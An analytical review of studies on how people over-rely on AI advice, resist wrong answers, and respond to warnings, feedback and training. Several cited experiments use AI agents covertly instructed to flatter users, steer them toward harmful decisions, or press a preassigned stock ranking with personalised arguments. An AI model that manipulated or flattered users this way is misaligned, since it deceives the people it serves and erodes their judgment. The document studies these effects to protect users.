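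The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because they hadn't given a first answer and people without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong anyway. We can estimate the effect more fairly from the drop in accuracy, which was about 14 points overall. People consulted the faulty chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles, so if it made no difference to the others, accuracy on those puzzles must have fallen by about 27 points. If these people would have got 46% right alone, they lost nearly 60% of their right answers. This is still a lot of overreliance, much more than in art or dermatology. The estimate would change if people who asked for help were worse at puzzles than those who didn't.

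The chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who had a faulty chatbot for more of the puzzles. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

People resisted wrong advice much better under some conditions than others. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people given neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

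Time pressure, by contrast, made people less likely to correct the chatbot's mistakes. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, compared with 6.2% when they had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. A nurse who takes a resilience test in a quiet room, with feedback after each question, could therefore score much better than she would on a busy ward.

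These experiments contain too little information about each person to measure individual resilience, and they weren't designed to. Each person had seven puzzles. The chatbot was wrong on about half, and people consulted it on about half of those, so a typical participant saw fewer than two wrong answers.

### Trust, thinking style and intelligence

A few personal traits might predict someone's resistance well enough to avoid the long process of testing it directly. Shaw and Nave gave people a three-item questionnaire about trust in AI, a five-item one about need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard), and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). All three were related to what people did when the chatbot was wrong.

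Shaw and Nave compared how often people accepted the wrong answer with how often they rejected it and found the right one. The odds of accepting it were 4.36 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. They were about half as high for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition (odds ratio 0.46) and about a third as high for each of fluid intelligence (0.37). These effects are large for such short measures.

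They are less impressive as a way to find resilient users. Overall, when people either accepted a wrong answer or corrected it, they accepted it 79% of the time. Applying the odds ratios to that average gives a rough idea of how often different people would accept one:

| | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in AI** | 46% | 79% | 94% |
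| **Need for cognition** | 89% | 79% | 63% |
| **Fluid intelligence** | 91% | 79% | 58% |

Someone who trusts AI less than about 84% of people do would still accept nearly half of the wrong answers, and someone with higher fluid intelligence than 84% of people would accept more than half. Any one person may be far from these figures, because people with the same score differ in ways the measures don't capture.

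Combining traits would predict resistance better. If their effects add up, someone one standard deviation below average in trust and one above average in both need for cognition and fluid intelligence would accept only about 13% of wrong answers. But the three traits are almost unrelated, so only about four people in 1,000 would be at least that far from average on all three, and nobody has checked whether such people do resist wrong advice.

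The traits also predicted less consistently than the pooled figures suggest. In the second experiment, trust predicted how often people followed the chatbot once they had asked it, but need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not, although that analysis combined right and wrong answers. Trusting people gained more from the chatbot when it was right and lost more when it was wrong, the same trade-off as in art, so a hospital that hired people for their distrust of AI would lose much of AI's benefit.

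Trust only loosely predicted who used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted it no more than once. Their accuracy was about the same whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong advice, because they hardly used it. The published averages imply that if we randomly picked one of these participants and one heavier user, the heavier user would have the higher trust score about 65% of the time, and the lighter user would have the higher need for cognition score about 56% of the time.

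Another possible predictor is how much a person already uses AI. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who used generative AI more often in daily life didn't request its advice more often, but they relied on the advice more once they had it. Regular users may be more vulnerable to overreliance, or they may have learned that the advice is usually good.

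### Doctors and planted errors

Researchers have tested whether professional skill protects against overreliance by planting errors in the AI advice they give to doctors. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wanted, and about 70% did. They were not told that one group's ChatGPT suggestions were free of errors while the other group's contained serious ones. The physicians with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

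AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the group with bad suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower than the group with good suggestions, which scored 84.9%. For naming the right diagnosis first, the difference was 18.3 points. The newsletter describes this as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had AI, and some of the gap may exist because the good suggestions helped, not because the bad ones did harm. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that the course didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, but it doesn't show whether the course helped.

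With only six cases per doctor, the trial also can't show whether every doctor slipped a little or a minority accepted nearly every error.

Differences between people were clearer in an experiment with radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

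| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, but the very experienced group resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the others. This is the best argument for wrong-advice tests, because a hospital that looked only at the results with right suggestions would have missed the difference.

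Even so, the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong, so a hospital couldn't treat long experience as proof of resilience. The conditions were also unusually hard, because the system was right ten times in a row, which encouraged people to trust it, and then wrong on 30% of cases.

### Other tasks and other weeks

A user who passes a wrong-advice test may not resist wrong advice as well at work, partly because the test makes her answer before she sees the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both clinicians and laypeople deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds. In ordinary use, people usually see the AI's answer first, so a test that makes them judge first probably overstates how well they resist. The test could still rank people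 correctly if everyone's resistance fell by the same amount, but answering first may help some people much more than others.

How the AI presents its advice also affects whether people follow it. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed the advice more when they saw the AI's two assessments agree, but seeing them disagree made no difference. Someone who passes a test with one display might therefore fail with another, even if the questions and the AI's errors are the same.

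It's also unclear whether someone who resists wrong advice in one subject will resist it in another. Liu's datasets can't show this because each study tested different people. Liu also doesn't claim to measure a stable trait.

The best evidence that people's gains from AI carry over from one kind of question to another comes from Riedl and Weidmann (2025). *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* used data on 667 people who answered questions with and without AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl co-wrote, adds that people who gained most from the AI on questions it could solve by itself also tended to gain most on questions it couldn't (correlation 0.80, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.96).

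This seems to conflict with the art study, in which people who did well after bad advice did badly after good advice. One explanation is that the people judging art could only accept or reject a recommendation, while people working with a chatbot can question it and use the parts that make sense. Someone who is good at this could benefit even when the chatbot's overall answer is wrong. If so, a test based on conversations might identify users who are selective rather than users who resist advice in general.

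But Riedl and Weidmann measured how much people improved with AI, not how well they resisted wrong advice. They also found that people who were better at seeing things from another's perspective worked better with AI. Their model had to allow for fluctuations from moment to moment, so part of what helps a person work with AI may change from one day to the next.

Evidence from a different kind of bad advice suggests that vulnerability depends on the subject. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with AI agents, some of which secretly tried to steer them toward a harmful option. People moved toward harmful options more often in financial decisions than in emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Those with lower self-esteem were more likely to do so in financial decisions,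 but self-esteem showed no clear link to choices in emotional ones, where people who cared more about social norms chose better.

If different traits protect people in different subjects, a single resilience score will be wrong for many of them. But each participant faced only one kind of decision, so the experiment couldn't test whether the same people would give in on both kinds. With just over 100 people per subject and several traits to compare, some of the differences between the two lists of predictors could be chance. The agent also set out to manipulate people, and a user who is good at spotting manipulation might be bad at spotting an assistant's honest mistakes.

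There is even less evidence on whether resistance lasts. Shaw and Nave tested each person only once. They suggest studying how people's trust changes as they use AI repeatedly, since it may fall after a user catches an error and rise after a month of good advice. The closest study to a retest is Karvelis and colleagues' work on human advice, which found that people's tendency to follow it was unstable over two weeks.

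A larger study could answer both questions. Researchers could give 200 people a wrong-advice test in two subjects and repeat it a month later with new questions. If scores in the two sessions correlated at 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.60, which is precise enough to show whether a pass is still informative a month later. But with 30 wrong-advice trials per subject, a quarter of the advice wrong and two minutes per question, each session would take eight hours, and by the end many people would probably be too tired to resist wrong advice.

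## Whether believing oneself exposed gives any protection

A user's belief that she is exposed to overreliance helps her only if it changes what she does. The applicant who asked about a deadline might accept that she is bad at spotting wrong answers and still not plan to open the official notice. She might plan to open it but never do so. Or she might open it, misread it and keep the assistant's date. So it matters whether people who feel vulnerable intend to check AI answers and whether they resist the wrong ones.

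### Feeling vulnerable and intending to check

*Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (Du, 2026) surveyed 432 students in China who used AI for learning. The students rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5 about how likely they were to trust wrong AI content, how well checking works, how much effort it takes, and whether they intended to do it.

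Students who felt more vulnerable intended more strongly to check (a correlation of 0.37), but they also tended to have more faith in checks and in their own ability to do them. Du uses a statistical model to try to separate these beliefs. When the other beliefs are equal, students who feel one standard deviation more vulnerable intend to check only 0.09 standard deviations more strongly, which is less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The link was slightly stronger for the belief that checks work (0.12). Students who thought skipping checks saved time and effort intended to check less (−0.11).

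The students agreed most with the statements about saving time and effort by not checking (average 3.82) and least with those about intending to check (3.21). Their average for feeling vulnerable was 3.48. Averages for different questions aren't strictly comparable, but these students seem to have found it easier to admit that AI could mislead them than to plan to check what it told them.

A survey taken at one time can't show that feeling vulnerable makes people intend to check, and Du did not observe whether the students actually checked. People's behavior may be less careful than their intentions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse.

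### Warning labels on a flattering assistant

If people underestimate their exposure, an obvious remedy is to warn them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute with someone. Each discussed the dispute with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

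One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, and this banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A third group's banner added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw this warning and a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The table shows how many standard deviations the two detailed warnings changed people's ratings by, compared with no label. Brackets give 95% intervals.

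| | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral trust in the AI** | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| **Trust in its performance** | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| **Seeing it as objective** | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| **Likelihood of using it again** | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| **Belief that one was in the right** | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

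The effects on trust and the other views of the AI were statistically significant but small. Even for the largest effect, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning has only about a 55% chance of trusting the AI less than a randomly chosen person who saw no label. The effects on people's views of their own dispute were not significant.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how people saw the AI without reliably reducing its influence. The evidence that the labels didn't reduce its influence is weaker than the title suggests. They planned to accept that a label had no meaningful effect only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The data didn't rule this out for either detailed warning when the outcome was people's belief that they were in the right. The estimated effects on this belief were also almost as large as those on trust in the AI's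 performance. The labels may therefore have reduced the AI's influence a little, but a reduction much above 0.2 standard deviations is unlikely.

The paper offers three explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels didn't reduce those feelings. People may also think the warning applies to others but not to them, a pattern called the third-person effect that resembles the bias blind spot. Or a label may make people think they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

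The third-person effect matters most for the precautionary argument. If it explains the result, the labels failed because people didn't believe they were exposed themselves, and a warning that convinced them might work better. If the flattery works through people's feelings, even a convincing warning might do little.

### Noticing the influence

People sometimes notice that an AI is influencing them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 American investors rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their job, income, household and values, but the evidence about the stocks stayed the same.

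To measure how much people changed their rankings, the researchers added up how many places each stock would have to move to turn one ranking into the other. The total is 0 for identical rankings and 4 for the most different ones.

| | Without tailoring | With tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt that the advice was tailored to them (1 to 7)** | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| **Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7)** | 4.46 | 5.20 |
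| **Changed their ranking** | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| **Average move toward the AI's ranking** | 0.98 | 1.48 |

Participants clearly noticed the tailoring, with a difference of 1.46 standard deviations between the groups, and those who received it also felt more influenced (0.41), but they still moved further towards the AI's ranking. Both groups started about 2.65 places from that ranking on average, and they closed roughly 37% of the gap without tailoring and 56% with it. Trust in the AI and views on whether its advice was right hardly differed between the groups. Tailoring also made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each stock, so its effect was limited to how they ranked the stocks.

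Rahman and colleagues conclude that recognizing influence is not the same as resisting it. Their results fit this conclusion, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Participants rated the influence after ranking the stocks again, so some may have inferred it from having changed their minds. Noticing the tailoring might also have helped a little, since we don't know how much they would have changed their rankings otherwise. All three stocks were reasonable choices, so someone who felt influenced by a good argument had no particular reason to resist.

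The experiment also offers some support for self-assessment, because the group whose rankings the AI changed more also felt more influenced on average. But the AI kept mentioning the investors' jobs and incomes, which was a strong clue. There is no such clue when an assistant gives a user the wrong deadline. The investors also reported their impressions only after they had changed their rankings.

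### Correcting people's view of their own skill

A user might take her exposure more seriously if she saw her own results instead of a general warning. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju had 249 people answer logic questions, see an AI's advice and answer again. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. About half then did a four-question tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The others answered the same four questions without this feedback, and everyone finished with six more questions.

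On the first six questions, people who overrated themselves under-relied on the AI. They corrected 27% of their wrong answers after right advice, compared with 58% for people who judged their scores accurately. Their confidence didn't protect them from wrong advice either. When the AI was wrong, they kept 27% of their right answers, while people who underrated themselves kept 67%.

Part of this apparent advantage of humility comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They compared each person's estimate with their score, so people who happened to do badly were more likely to count as overrating themselves.

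The tutorial seemed to improve self-assessment. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. The same problem affects the changes in reliance. After the tutorial, people who had overrated themselves kept 52% of their right answers against wrong advice, up from 29%, while people who had underrated themselves kept 30%, down from 72%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial gave the second group an illusion of being better than the AI.

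Liu reanalyzed the data by comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, which largely avoids regression to the mean. When the advice was wrong, the tutorial changed the accuracy of final answers by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −8.9 to 6.0). The tutorial may have helped slightly or done some harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

This may be because the tutorial taught people how good they were at logic, not how often they give up a right answer when an AI contradicts them. A better test of the precautionary argument, which none of these experiments ran, would show each person her own results on trials where the AI's advice was wrong and then measure whether she resisted wrong advice more often in later trials.

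### Changing the task instead of the belief

Researchers have had more success changing the conditions in which people use advice. Financial incentives alone helped somewhat in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, and incentives with immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But users can rarely arrange immediate feedback for themselves.

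A user can, however, answer before she sees the AI's advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains that this might help because people who see an AI's recommendation first tend to anchor on it, shifting their own judgment toward it.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its advice and an explanation. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The last row of the table is approximate because it is calculated from the other figures.

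| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after an answer, a click or a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| **Right overall** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right when the AI was right** | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The three methods made people much more likely to find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But they restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice, and people without any AI did far better on those meals. The three methods' results didn't differ significantly, so answering first may work no better than waiting half a minute.

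The methods may also have made people about 5 points less accurate when the AI was right. In this experiment the gain and the loss roughly canceled out, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. With a more accurate AI, the loss would outweigh the gain. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time and the effects stayed the same size, people would gain about 1 point from resisting its errors and lose nearly 5 from ignoring its right answers. The methods would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time.

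So when a user answers first and a good assistant disagrees, she should treat the disagreement as a reason to look the matter up rather than simply stick to her answer. Answering first then takes her some extra time, but it doesn't have to make her miss the assistant's right answers.

Later research also suggests that the method matters. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an AI asked people questions that prompted them to reflect on its suggestions. They became more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones, which is better than making them resist advice in general.

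Hiding the AI's answers altogether can make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw an AI's two candidate answers with people who worked through smaller parts of each problem without seeing its answers. On 122 low-confidence questions, those who saw the answers were 25.1 points more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, so hiding the answers gave no clear protection.

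People may also dislike methods that slow them down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier findings that people often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated the slower designs as more complex, but they weren't significantly less willing to use them frequently.

A user who thinks she accepts an AI's wrong answers has a reason to make a habit of answering first, or to set a limit above which she always checks, even if it slows her down. The habit could then protect her when she isn't thinking about her exposure. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested whether people who believe they are exposed are more likely to adopt such habits or keep to them.

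### Small doses of misleading AI

Another idea is to train people by letting an AI mislead them in a safe setting. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes training of this kind based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. According to the theory, people who meet a weak version of a persuasive argument and work out how to answer it are better at resisting stronger versions later.

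In Komissarov's courses, students use AI on tasks with gradually higher stakes and run into its failures, such as invented references and flattery. They learn to decide whether to accept an output, verify it or take it to an expert. Komissarov argues that a student who has been fooled by invented references will resist them better than one who has only heard about them.

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether believing oneself exposed to overreliance on AI gives any protection. Komissarov describes the approach as empirically untested in this field and reports only informal observations that students in the course started out trusting AI, became frustrated and ended up more selective. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the course caused this change or a few months of ordinary use would have done the same.

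There is more evidence that inoculation works against misinformation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made people more discerning without making them distrustful in general. But it also cites five studies in which 7,286 people learned to recognize emotional manipulation and became no better at telling true claims from false ones unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed material such as social media posts, so the benefits may not carry over to conversations with an assistant.

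The benefits of training people to spot manipulation seem least likely to carry over to plain factual errors. Manipulative posts often share features that people can learn to spot, such as emotional language or scapegoating, but a wrong drug dose has no such features. Training might work better against flattery, because users can learn to be suspicious when an assistant takes their side in a quarrel.

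Exposure alone probably isn't enough to protect users from overreliance. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) suggests that repeatedly judging AI-generated content may be a kind of inoculation, but this is a conjecture. Ordinary use rarely reveals which answers were wrong, so training would have to point out each error soon after the person accepted it.

A fair test also has to include correct answers. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) includes a trial of four briefings on 100 personas, apparently played by an AI model. All four briefings reduced how believable the personas found false claims, but the trial used only false claims, so it can't show whether the briefings improved judgment or just increased doubt.

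This difference could determine whether training is worthwhile. Suppose a course raises the share of wrong answers that a user rejects from 20% to 40%, and the share of right answers she rejects from 10% to 15%. If her assistant is wrong 5% of the time, she will reject 10 more wrong answers and about 48 more right ones in every 1,000. If she looks up each answer she rejects, she spends some extra time and avoids up to 10 mistakes. If she goes with her own guess instead, the course may leave her worse off.
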